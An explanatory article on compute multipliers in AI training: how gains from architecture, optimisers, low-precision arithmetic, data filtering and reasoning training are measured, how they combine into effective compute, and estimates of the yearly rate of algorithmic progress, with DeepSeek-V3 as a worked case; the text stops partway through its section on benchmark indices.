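# Compute Multipliers in AI Research: How Efficiency Gains Spread Capability and How Labs Account for Them

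## What a compute multiplier is

A compute multiplier is the factor by which an improvement in method or engineering cuts the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance. An improvement that halves the computation is a 2x multiplier, and researchers often use the term for the improvement itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, algorithmic advances and data as three inputs to progress at the frontier of AI. A compute multiplier expresses gains from algorithms, and often from data, in terms of compute, so a developer can compare a better training procedure or cleaner text with buying more chips.

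### Training compute, loss and the scaling curve

A language model is a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that together predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training adjusts the parameters over a great many examples. The arithmetic this takes is the training compute, and its unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. For the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a common rule of thumb puts the total at

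C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training run. Each parameter accounts for about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training procedure works out how to correct the error. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, use this rule for a series of small research models. The largest has about 2.4 billion parameters by their way of counting and read some 50 billion tokens, which comes to roughly 7 × 10^20 FLOP. A commercial model is a different affair. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on a reasoning model of that name, gives 30 trillion tokens for the main training phase and 35 billion parameters at work on each token. The same rule yields about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, almost nine thousand times as much.

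Developers train such models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers), then turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model.

The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the pretraining loss. Researchers test the model on text it has never processed and record the probability it gave to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, so lower is better. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The models of Karypis and colleagues range from a perplexity of about 30 at the smallest size to about 10 at the largest. This measure has a major limitation.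 Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

Plot loss against training compute for a series of models built to one recipe and the points fall on a smooth line, the scaling curve. Microsoft AI fits it with

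L = A × C^(−α) + E

Here E is the error that no amount of compute removes, because text is partly unpredictable, A sets the size of the rest, and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. For the standard recipe, Karypis and colleagues obtained α = 0.0574 and E = 0.641. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 12% of the reducible loss, and twice the compute removes only about 4%. (With just five models on the curve the fit is loose, and they report that any E between 0.3 and 1.0 suits their data nearly as well.)

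Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a less technical version of the curve in a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In his example, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. The figures are illustrative, but the shape of the curve is right. Each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so it is natural to state efficiency gains as multiples too.

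### Definition and measurement

An improvement in method shifts the scaling curve, so that every level of performance costs less than before. Let C_old(P) be the compute that the old method needs to reach performance level P, and C_new(P) the compute that the new method needs. The compute multiplier at P is

M(P) = C_old(P) / C_new(P)

Microsoft AI calls the same ratio "efficiency gain", and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) calls it "compute-equivalent gain". *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) uses the name "compute multiplier" and applies the ratio to optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training.

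*LeRoPE* is a good example because its gain is so small. A transformer needs information about each token's position in the text. The usual method rotates parts of the model's internal vectors at fixed rates. Karypis and colleagues let the model learn the rates during training, which adds 32 parameters. They trained models of five sizes with each method and drew a loss curve for each method. For each new model, they used the old method's curve to find how much compute that method would have needed to reach the same loss, then divided that by the compute the new model had used. At the largest size the ratio was 1.034, which means the old method needs 3.4% more compute to reach the same loss.

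The saving is hard to see in the raw losses. At the second-smallest size, the change lowered perplexity only from 18.24 to 18.13, which on the fitted curve is worth about 4% of the training compute. Differences this small can also arise by chance, since two runs of the same recipe end at slightly different losses. The team repeated the runs at that size three times with different random seeds, and the worst run of the new method still beat the best run of the old. They did not repeat the larger sizes, so the 3.4% figure is based on single runs.

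A multiplier of 1.3 means that the old method needs 30% more compute than the new one, but switching saves only 23%, since 1/1.3 is about 0.77. A 2x multiplier saves half the compute, and a 10x multiplier saves nine tenths.

The other is that M depends on P, both on its level and on the choice of measure. Gundlach and colleagues therefore define the gain as a function of compute, and any single multiplier is the value of that function at one level of compute. Microsoft AI scores its experiments on nearly 40 sets of held-out text and combines the scores into one number, giving code half the weight. One design it tried had a multiplier of 1.06 on mathematics and 0.99 on general knowledge, a small gain on the first and a tiny loss on the second. With the company's weights, the multiplier was 1.03. Another company that weighted the text differently could run the same experiment and report a different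 multiplier.

### Sizes, and how gains combine

Amodei's essay is probably the best-known description of these gains from inside a frontier developer, a company training models at or near the highest capability of the day. In Amodei's account, a 2x multiplier lets a company reach 40% on the coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds many such gains, often small (about 1.2x), sometimes medium (about 2x), and very occasionally large (about 10x).

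Amodei doesn't list the gains behind these sizes, and outsiders cannot check them. Public experiments fit the lower end. Gundlach and colleagues tested common changes to transformer training one at a time, and most gave less than 2x. *LeRoPE*'s multiplier of 1.034 would fall below even Amodei's small class.

Small gains matter because they compound. Suppose a developer adopts several improvements in turn, and write C0 for the compute needed to reach P at the start, C1 after the first improvement, and so on up to Cn. Then

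C0/Cn = (C0/C1) × (C1/C2) × … × (Cn−1/Cn)

since everything between the first and last terms cancels. The total multiplier is the product of the single ones. Four gains of 1.2x and one of 2x make 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 2, or about 4.1x. Three of the five could be too dull for anyone outside the company to notice.

The identity is exact when researchers measure each gain on top of the previous ones at the same P. Microsoft AI does roughly this by adding each change that passes its tests to the baseline, which the next candidate then has to beat. Measuring each gain separately against one old baseline and then multiplying is valid only if the gains are independent, meaning that each keeps its size whatever else the developer has changed. Real gains often overlap, because two changes may fix the same weakness. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues on very small models, the separate gains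 over an older type of network multiplied to 21.7x, but putting all the changes into one model gave 7.9x. If the five gains in the example overlapped to the same degree (on a logarithmic scale), their combined gain would be about 2.6x instead of 4.1x.

### Effective compute

A developer with a multiplier of 4.1x and a budget of 10^25 FLOP can train a model as good as the old method would have produced with 4.1 × 10^25. That larger figure is the effective compute of the run:

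effective compute = M × physical training compute

The idea predates the term "compute multiplier". In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) asked how much compute it would have taken to scale up the models of 2012 until they matched those of 2018. They estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments grew 7.5 million times over that period, through better algorithms and more physical computation combined. As Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, if the compute needed for a fixed performance halves every year, effective compute doubles every year.

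Effective compute is defined relative to a reference point, a date or model whose methods count as 1x. It also depends on a measure of performance, so any flaws in that measure affect it too. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on regulation, points out that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the benchmark or loss used to calculate it. The paper adds that effective compute is harder to measure than training compute, partly because post-training can greatly improve performance with little extra computation. Measuring the same model at the end of pretraining and again as a finished product will therefore give different amounts of effective compute.

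### Two ways to spend a multiplier

A developer can use an efficiency gain to train the same model for less money, or a better model for the same amount. The table applies the example to Amodei's illustrative curve, on which a tenfold increase in spending adds 20 percentage points to the score. The scores between Amodei's own figures are interpolations.

| Gains adopted | Multiplier | Cost of a model that solves 40% | Score of a $10 million model |
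|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1x | $10 million | 40% |
| One of 1.2x | 1.2x | $8.3 million | about 42% |
| Four of 1.2x | 2.1x | $4.8 million | about 46% |
| Four of 1.2x and one of 2x | 4.1x | $2.4 million | about 52% |

In the last row, a lab can match the old model with about a quarter of the compute, or train a model 12 points better with the same compute as before. James Betker's blog post *Compute Multipliers* (2023) compares a 20% gain to having 20% more GPUs, the chips that do the training. Betker estimates that even a 5% gain saves a company with 4,000 GPUs about $5 million, and the company can use that gain to run fewer chips, shorten the training run or train a better model.

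Amodei says that in practice companies choose a better model over a cheaper one. In Amodei's view, more capable systems are so valuable that companies put the savings straight back into training, and total spending rises. Amodei is not a neutral source, because the claim was part of an argument for US export controls on chips, which depends on chips staying scarce and valuable. But Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* reaches the same conclusion. It responds to a widespread suggestion that the efficient training of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models would reduce demand for GPUs. Its argument is strongest for innovations that both improve the best achievable model and make training cheaper. A company with a fixed budget and a modest goal may well prefer the cheaper model.

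### Cheaper chips and better utilisation

Amodei's curve is in dollars, while the definition of M is in FLOP. The two are linked:

cost of reaching P = C(P) × price of a chip-hour / (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilisation)

A compute multiplier in the strict sense lowers C(P), the number of operations. Cheaper or faster chips lower the price of each FLOP without changing that number. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make this distinction between compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. Better utilisation doesn't change the number of operations either. Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and raising utilisation gets more FLOP out of each hour on the same chip. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, a widely used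 way of organising one of the transformer's main calculations. It saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count, so a measure based on FLOP doesn't capture the improvement.

A design can be more efficient in FLOP but less efficient in training time. Microsoft AI compared its own design with a more common one that spreads the model's specialised sub-networks over every layer. This design, which scored 1.03 in FLOP, scored 0.82 in training time because the company's hardware ran it less efficiently, so Microsoft AI kept its own. The company still uses FLOP for most of its comparisons because engineers have spent years speeding up the established designs, which puts new designs at a disadvantage when training times are compared.

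Amodei defines the term more broadly. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a compute multiplier can be a change to the model's architecture or "simply a way of running the model more efficiently on the underlying hardware", and new generations of hardware "have the same effect" on the curve. Most academic measures exclude new hardware and more efficient use of hardware, as did the yearly estimate that Amodei's team published in 2020. The forum post *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* uses both the broad and narrow definitions, splitting effective compute in two ways. One split separates hardware resources from the efficiency of their use, because hardware is scarce and makes up most of the cost of pretraining. The post does not call either split better. The broad definition is the useful one for a company's budget, since a dollar saved by faster code is worth as much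 as a dollar saved by a better architecture. Only the improvements counted by the narrow definition change how many FLOP it takes to train a model of a given ability.

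## Where efficiency gains come from

A new architecture can reduce the compute needed to process each token, and with a better optimiser or better training text, a model can learn as much from fewer tokens. Engineers can also run the same number of operations in fewer chip-hours. Reinforcement learning and longer thinking raise a model's ability after pretraining. Most public measurements of these gains come from open-weight developers, which publish their models' parameters for anyone to download. DeepSeek-V3, a language model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, combines many of these gains and has an unusually detailed public record.

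### Architecture

Before the transformer, language models were usually recurrent networks, which read a text token by token and compress everything so far into a single state. *Attention Residuals* (2026), a paper from the Kimi team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how the transformer replaced recurrence with attention, which lets each position in a text draw selectively on all earlier positions. Since positions don't have to be processed in order, chips can also process a whole training passage in parallel, which saves time. The better access to earlier text saves FLOP, by an amount that depends on the scale of training.

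A dense transformer uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of each layer into small sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 256 such experts in nearly every layer. The router activates eight of them for each token, and one additional shared expert processes every token. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. This requires about as many FLOP per token as a dense model with 37 billion parameters, while all 671 billion are available to store knowledge.

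*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025) puts V3's training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token, against 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 2,448 billion for a dense 405-billion-parameter Llama model. The paper states that mixture-of-experts models match or beat dense ones with an order of magnitude less computation. The comparison with Llama fits that claim, with a ratio of 9.8, but the ratio for Qwen is only 1.6. The three models also differ in their training data and much else, so neither ratio is a multiplier for the architecture alone.

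If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the rest learn little and the chips that hold them sit idle. Developers usually penalize uneven routing, but this reduces accuracy somewhat. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a small bias that affects only which experts the router chooses. After each training step, the software lowers the bias by 0.001 for overloaded experts and raises it by 0.001 for underloaded ones. Developers have since made their models even sparser. Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that activates 16 of 896 experts, or 104 billion parameters, per token.

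Other changes concern attention. When a transformer generates text, it stores key and value vectors for every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. DeepSeek compresses this key-value cache into a much smaller vector. Zhao and colleagues report that V3 needs 70 kilobytes per token of context, compared with 327 for the Qwen model and 516 for the Llama model. For a conversation of 128,000 tokens, that is about 9 gigabytes for V3 and 66 for Llama. The compression makes the finished model cheaper to run but does little for pretraining, in which the model processes whole passages at once and doesn't use the cache.

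Kimi Delta Attention goes further and replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size state. For each new token, the layer looks up what the state already holds under that token's key and writes in only the difference from the new value. Zhang et al. (2025), of the Kimi team, report that a model combining these layers with ordinary attention outperforms full attention in like-for-like tests on both short and long texts.

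The Kimi team also measured a multiplier for a single technique. In a standard transformer, every layer adds its output to a running sum, and the next layer receives only that sum, so the contributions of early layers become more and more diluted. With attention residuals, each layer instead receives a weighted mixture of earlier outputs, and the weights vary with the token. A version that uses fewer resources groups the layers into blocks and mixes the block totals. The team trained models of several sizes with and without the change, and the block version matched the loss of a baseline trained with 1.25 times as much compute. Raschka's *attention residuals* describes a larger test, in which the team trained two 48-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same data, 1 trillion tokens followed by about 400 billion of higher quality. The model with attention residuals matched or beat the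 other on every benchmark reported.

Another company has tried the technique, which is rare for gains of this kind. The Alice AI team at Yandex, a Russian company, tested it on models of 5 to 15 billion parameters in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.017, and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, rose by about 3 points. Yandex built the technique into its next model, along with Kimi Delta Attention.

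A gain of 1.25x is typical of published results for single changes to an already modern design. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) measures gains of 1.13x to 1.29x for a new sparse architecture over a standard mixture of experts, with no trend across four scales. Larger reported gains usually combine several changes. Moonshot credits *Kimi K3* with about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor, from the combined effect of attention residuals, Kimi Delta Attention, sparser experts, and new training and data recipes. If attention residuals kept their 1.25x gain in that model, the other changes combined would account for a factor of about 2.

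### Balancing model size and data

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between parameters and tokens. Under the rule C = 6 × N × D, a model with a quarter of the parameters can be trained on four times as many tokens for the same compute. Early research on scaling concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into larger models. DeepMind revisited the question in 2022 with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training on four times as much data with the same compute (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026).

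The reason lies in the form of the scaling law that DeepMind fitted:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, the second term is the loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the loss from having too little text. Adding parameters or text shrinks the corresponding term, with diminishing returns. When one term is small and the other is large, shifting compute toward reducing the larger one lowers the total loss. Gopher had too many parameters for its text, so a smaller model trained on more text could use the same compute more efficiently. This gain required no new algorithm or faster chip, but a developer can get it only once, because nothing is left to correct after the split is balanced.

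Many developers now deliberately depart from the compute-optimal balance between model size and training data. That balance minimises training compute, but a company with many users also pays for every answer. A smaller model trained for longer needs more compute to reach a given loss but less to run. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says the South Korean model's designers put speed at run time ahead of strictly compute-optimal training.

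### Optimisers

AdamW, long the standard optimiser and DeepSeek's choice for V3, sets the size of the change to each parameter separately. Muon, a recent rival, treats each matrix of parameters as a unit. It keeps a running average of recent gradients (the changes that would reduce the error fastest) and approximately orthogonalises the resulting matrix, which evens out its strength across directions so that a few don't dominate. Each Muon step takes more computation than an AdamW step, but training needs fewer steps.

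Estimates of how much training compute the Muon optimiser saves over AdamW vary. *Muon* (2025) finds that it reaches any given loss with 48–52% of AdamW's FLOP, a multiplier of about 2x. *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) reports a multiplier of 1.55x, with a confidence interval of 1.49 to 1.63, and 2.01x for a modified version. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) finds a much smaller saving of 10–15% of tokens, or 1.11x to 1.18x. The experiments used different models, batch sizes and settings. Tuning also matters a lot, because comparing against a poorly tuned AdamW inflates the measured gain. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) describes one safeguard, which is to halve and double settings such as the learning rate (the size of each step) and check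 that no alternative lowers the loss by more than noise.

Savings in FLOPs can also fail to shorten training. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) trained pairs of models from identical starting parameters, one with Muon and one with AdamW. Muon won every comparison at equal data, but AdamW was ahead on the language models at equal training time, because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the running time. Better engineering recovers much of this loss. Muon needs each matrix in one place, while large training runs split matrices across many chips. Yandex arranged the work so that chips orthogonalise one group of matrices while the next is still in transit, which roughly halved the time of an optimiser step. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) cites faster convergence and better stability as the reasons DeepSeek switched most of its next generation to Muon.

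### Low-precision arithmetic and communication

Chips multiply numbers faster when the numbers are stored in fewer bits. When DeepSeek trained V3, most developers used a 16-bit format, but DeepSeek did most of V3's matrix multiplications in FP8, an 8-bit format. In theory, this doubles the speed of those multiplications. The number of operations stays the same, so the change reduces chip-hours but not FLOP.

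Eight bits can represent only a few distinct values, and one unusually large number in a group stretches the scale and makes the others less precise. DeepSeek therefore rescales the signals passing through the network in groups of 128 values and the parameters in blocks of 128 by 128. Adding up the products introduces another error, because DeepSeek's chips kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In one test this produced errors of nearly 2%, so DeepSeek's code moves the partial sums to 32-bit storage after every 128 products. Sensitive parts such as the router and the attention calculation stay in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models over about 1 trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version, which the company considers ordinary random variation. Even if a 0.25% difference were real, it would be equivalent to losing only roughly 6% of the compute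 on a scaling curve like the one that Karypis and colleagues fitted.

The experts of a large model sit on many chips, so every token's data has to travel between them. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes such training as fundamentally limited by communication unless engineers design for it. In V3, communication would have taken about as long as computation. DeepSeek wrote a scheduling method, DualPipe, that runs two batches through the model in opposite directions, so that the chips can compute on one while sending data for the other. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four of the cluster's eight-chip machines. Like FP8, these measures only reduce training time.

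### Data selection

Training on a token of spam takes as many FLOP as training on a token from a textbook, so filtering the text raises what a model learns per operation. In one of the few controlled comparisons by a commercial developer, Yandex trained four models from scratch on 2 trillion tokens each. It started with an older data mixture, a published architecture and its previous settings, then replaced them one after another. Filtering the data mattered more than any other change it tested.

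| Configuration | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.03 | |
| With new data | 66.95 | +3.92 |
| With new data and architecture | 68.61 | +1.66 |
| With new data, architecture and training settings | 69.12 | +0.51 |

The new data brought almost two thirds of the total gain and improved all 13 measures. Later steps had less uniform effects, and the final change of settings raised mathematics scores but cut the English MMLU-Pro result from 60.9 to 56.8. The order of the steps favours data, because the first step gets full credit for any gain it shares with later ones. The gains are measured in points, so converting them into compute multipliers would require a curve of the baseline's score against compute.

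Finding better data takes a lot of compute. Yandex looked up web pages that answered its factual test questions and found that more than 60% were missing from its training text. Some had never been collected, and earlier filters had removed others. The team then used a large language model to label several hundred thousand documents, and trained two smaller classifiers on them, with 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters. The larger classifier found valuable pages that the smaller one rejected, but running it on the whole collection would have taken more than 200,000 chip-hours. Yandex first applied filters that needed less compute, so the larger classifier read only about 5% of the collection. This kept about 95% of the relevant documents and used less than a tenth of the compute. The final model's training FLOP count does not include any of this work.

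Rewriting training text can also help. In a small experiment, Yandex added reworded versions of encyclopedia pages, and questions about them, to a training mixture that otherwise repeated the original pages. The score on a factual test rose by 6.9 points, from 59.5. However, multipliers measured in small experiments may not hold at larger scale. When Yandex moved to much longer training runs with far more text, the expected gains did not appear, probably because each useful fact made up a smaller share of the text. Yandex recovered the gains by rewriting about 30% of its much larger collection of factual web pages.

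A.X K2's developers also credit data for their model's progress. It scored over 30 points higher than its predecessor on some benchmarks, despite training on about 8.5 trillion tokens to the predecessor's 10 trillion. This comparison is weaker evidence than Yandex's because A.X K2 and its predecessor differ in more than their data.

### What DeepSeek-V3 cost

V3's pretraining used 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, the rule of thumb gives

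C = 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Zhao and colleagues' figure of 250 billion FLOP per token gives a slightly higher total, 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, because the rule of thumb leaves out the computation for comparing tokens in attention.

DeepSeek ran this training on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips in just under two months. Pretraining took 2.664 million chip-hours, lengthening the texts the model can handle took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total of 2.788 million chip-hours would cost $5.576 million, the figure behind the headlines about a $6 million model.

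The model's innovations contributed to this low cost in different ways:

| Innovation | Training FLOP | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Far fewer per token than a dense model of the same total size | Fewer, though communication takes back part of the saving |
| Load balancing by bias | Slightly fewer for the same performance, as it avoids the usual penalty | Fewer, as fewer chips sit idle |
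| Predicting two tokens ahead | More per token, in return for better benchmark scores | Same trade-off |
| 8-bit arithmetic | No change | Up to half on most matrix multiplications |
| DualPipe and faster communication | No change | Fewer, as chips wait less for data |
| Compressed key-value cache | Little change | Little change in pretraining; large savings when generating text |

The $5.576 million covers only one successful run. DeepSeek's technical report states that the figure excludes earlier research and ablations, the trial runs that test one change at a time. It also excludes salaries and failed runs. V3's post-training used outputs from DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models (a case of distillation), and the figure leaves out the cost of developing those models too. Trial runs alone can be a large expense. Yandex trained its four comparison models on a total of 8 trillion tokens,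 nearly half the 17.5 trillion used in the main training phase of its final model.

Amodei also distinguishes the cost of a run from the cost of a company. According to press reports that he could not confirm, DeepSeek had about 50,000 chips of the H800's generation, worth around $1 billion. The V3 run would have used about 4% of them. The rest are used for research and for larger models that are not ready or need more than one attempt. On this view, DeepSeek's total spending was not vastly different from that of US companies.

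Amodei also argued that V3 was "on-trend at best". Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "a few $10M's", and Amodei guessed that the cost of a given level of performance was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model as good as Sonnet should have cost three to four times less by the time of V3. He judged V3 weaker than Sonnet by about a factor of 2 on the scaling curve, so a model of its quality should have cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

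Most of the inputs are Amodei's own estimates, and the eightfold figure looks a little high. Amodei describes V3 as close to US models 7 to 10 months older. If costs fall fourfold a year, they would fall by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that time, or 4.5 to 6.3 after doubling to allow for V3's lower quality. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3's run was 5.4 times cheaper, which is within that range. "On trend" is therefore a fair description, though "at best" depends on how Amodei rounds the numbers.

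### Reasoning training and longer thinking

The gains described so far make it cheaper to pretrain a model of a given quality. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which is the same size as V3, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, attributes R1's advanced reasoning to reinforcement learning and rates the model on a par with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time.

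In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model writes several attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, a program grades them, and training makes the steps of the successful attempts more likely. This doesn't make the model better at predicting ordinary web text, so the pretraining loss isn't expected to fall and can rise. A developer who tracks only that loss would record no progress between V3 and R1.

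Yandex's tests suggest that such training can build on abilities a pretrained model already has. Yandex gave programming problems to Nvidia's pretrained Nemotron-3-Super without any worked examples. The model solved 34.7% of them at the first attempt and 59.8% in at least one of eight attempts. It could therefore solve a further quarter of the problems, but not reliably, and making those correct answers more frequent would raise the first-attempt score without adding any knowledge. The pretrained version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a more extreme case. It scored about the same as Yandex's model on MMLU-Pro (66.5% against 66.8%) and solved 38.1% of programming problems when the prompt contained a worked example, but its scores stayed close to zero in the reasoning tests without examples.

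Reinforcement learning was cheap at first. Amodei wrote in early 2025 that raising spending on this stage from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that making R1 from V3 had probably cost very little. He didn't expect this to last, because companies were already working to scale spending on the stage to hundreds of millions of dollars and more. The boundary between pretraining and post-training has also become less clear. Yandex ends pretraining with 280 billion tokens of reasoning and tool-use examples, about 1.5% of the total, and finds that the tool-use examples improve the results of post-training.

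Longer thinking at run time can improve a model's answers without changing its parameters. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and each step becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next. Yandex showed this effect in several already trained models by varying only the prompt. Scores on a set of 500 mathematics problems generally rose when the worked examples in the prompt contained longer reasoning, though the response varied by model.

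This gain requires extra compute for every answer. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, or 74 billion FLOP for a model of R1's size. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes about 7 × 10^14 FLOP, and V3's pretraining took as much compute as 4.4 billion such answers. An extra page of reasoning adds very little compute for a single hard problem, but for a service with hundreds of millions of users, the total can soon exceed the compute used for training.

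## How efficiency gains are measured, and how fast they add up

A developer can measure one improvement by training models with and without it. The combined effect of a year's improvements across the field is harder to measure, because few people train old designs at modern scale and companies publish little about their new ones. Researchers have tried four main approaches: counting the compute needed to reach a fixed target, fitting an equation to many published models, merging benchmark scores into a single scale, and converting the effect of a post-training technique into an equivalent amount of training compute.

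Some papers report the factor by which the required compute falls each year, and others report how long it takes to halve. A halving time of h months corresponds to a yearly factor of

r = 2^(12/h)

so compute that halves every 12 months falls 2x a year, and compute that halves every 6 months falls 4x a year.

### Reaching a fixed target

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, by Hernandez and Brown, measures how much compute later image classifiers needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. Their retrained copy of AlexNet had the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. They then trained later designs, mostly from public code, until each matched that score. They calculated each design's training compute by multiplying the FLOP per image by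 the number of images in a pass through the collection and by the number of passes.

By 2019 the most efficient design, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes and half as many FLOP per pass. Chips following Moore's law would have become 11 times more efficient over the same period. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 1.68x a year, which is the figure Amodei quotes from their 2020 paper.

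This method needs no statistical model, but the details of training affect the result. Lowering the learning rate smoothly instead of in sudden steps often raised the measured gain by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have cut the 44x gain to 30x. Over seven years, that would lower the yearly gain only from about 1.7x to 1.6x.

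The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold saving in compute over three years, or 3.9x a year. The method also can't measure the progress that first makes a capability possible, because there is no earlier system for comparison. For example, they think scaling up an early game-playing system until it could play Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times the compute or more. They therefore expected their figure to be an underestimate.

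*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applies the same idea to recent language models. For each of several score levels on a combined benchmark index, it fits a line through the models that each set a new record for reaching that level with the least training compute. The 60× in the title is an average of the slopes, weighted by the author's judgement. Anson Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, lists more cautious results from the same work: a median of 16×, and an overall guess of 20× with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

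Each line rests on a handful of models, so a single pair can distort it. Ho's example is GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or about 244 million, over a year. The pair mostly reflects how much compute each company chose to spend, rather than what the field learned in a month.

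### Fitting an equation to many models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated the rate from published results instead of retraining old designs. They started from DeepMind's scaling law for parameters N and training tokens D, and assumed that better methods make each parameter and token worth more every year. With Y for the year of publication and Y0 for a reference year, the equation becomes

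L = E + A / (N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y0)))^a + B / (D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y0)))^b

Here g_N and g_D are the yearly growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. A model published later can reach the same loss with smaller N and D. The team's preferred version sets E to zero because the data were too noisy to estimate it. It also gives A and B separate values for each set of test text.

The inputs were the size, training tokens, publication date and perplexity of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. Each model had a score on one of three standard tests based on Wikipedia articles or on an older collection called Penn Treebank. The team compared about 90 versions of the equation by leaving out one model at a time, fitting each version to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the omitted model's perplexity.

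Since training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two growth rates add up, and the halving time is

ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

The median estimate was 8.4 months, or 2.7x a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months (6.3x to 1.8x a year). The paper's summary rounds this to 8 to 9 months. Pooling the ten best versions of the equation gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a much wider interval, from 1.5 to 17.6 months (256x to 1.6x a year).

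The team also used Shapley values, a technique from game theory, to estimate how much of the improvement in perplexity came from scale. The technique averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have been added. Scaling accounted for 60–95% of the gains and better algorithms for 5–40%. For example, more parameters and text accounted for 81% of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3. Algorithms can have improved quickly and still account for the smaller share, because physical compute was growing even faster, doubling about every six months.

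The dataset ends before the first reasoning models, and a method based on pretraining loss would have missed most of their progress. The equation also can't separate improvements in the training text from improvements in how models use the same text, because both reduce the number of tokens a model needs. The "algorithmic progress" in the 2024 results therefore includes the effect of cleaner data.

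### Stitching benchmarks together

Benchmarks measure what finished models can do, including the effects of post-training, but most stop being useful within a year or two. Weak models all score near zero on a hard test and strong models all score near 100% on an easy one, so no single test covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) solved this by putting many tests on one scale, which is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

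The method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who answered different questions. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, so a right answer to a hard question counts for more than one to an easy question. In the AI version, models take the place of students and whole benchmarks take the place of questions:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

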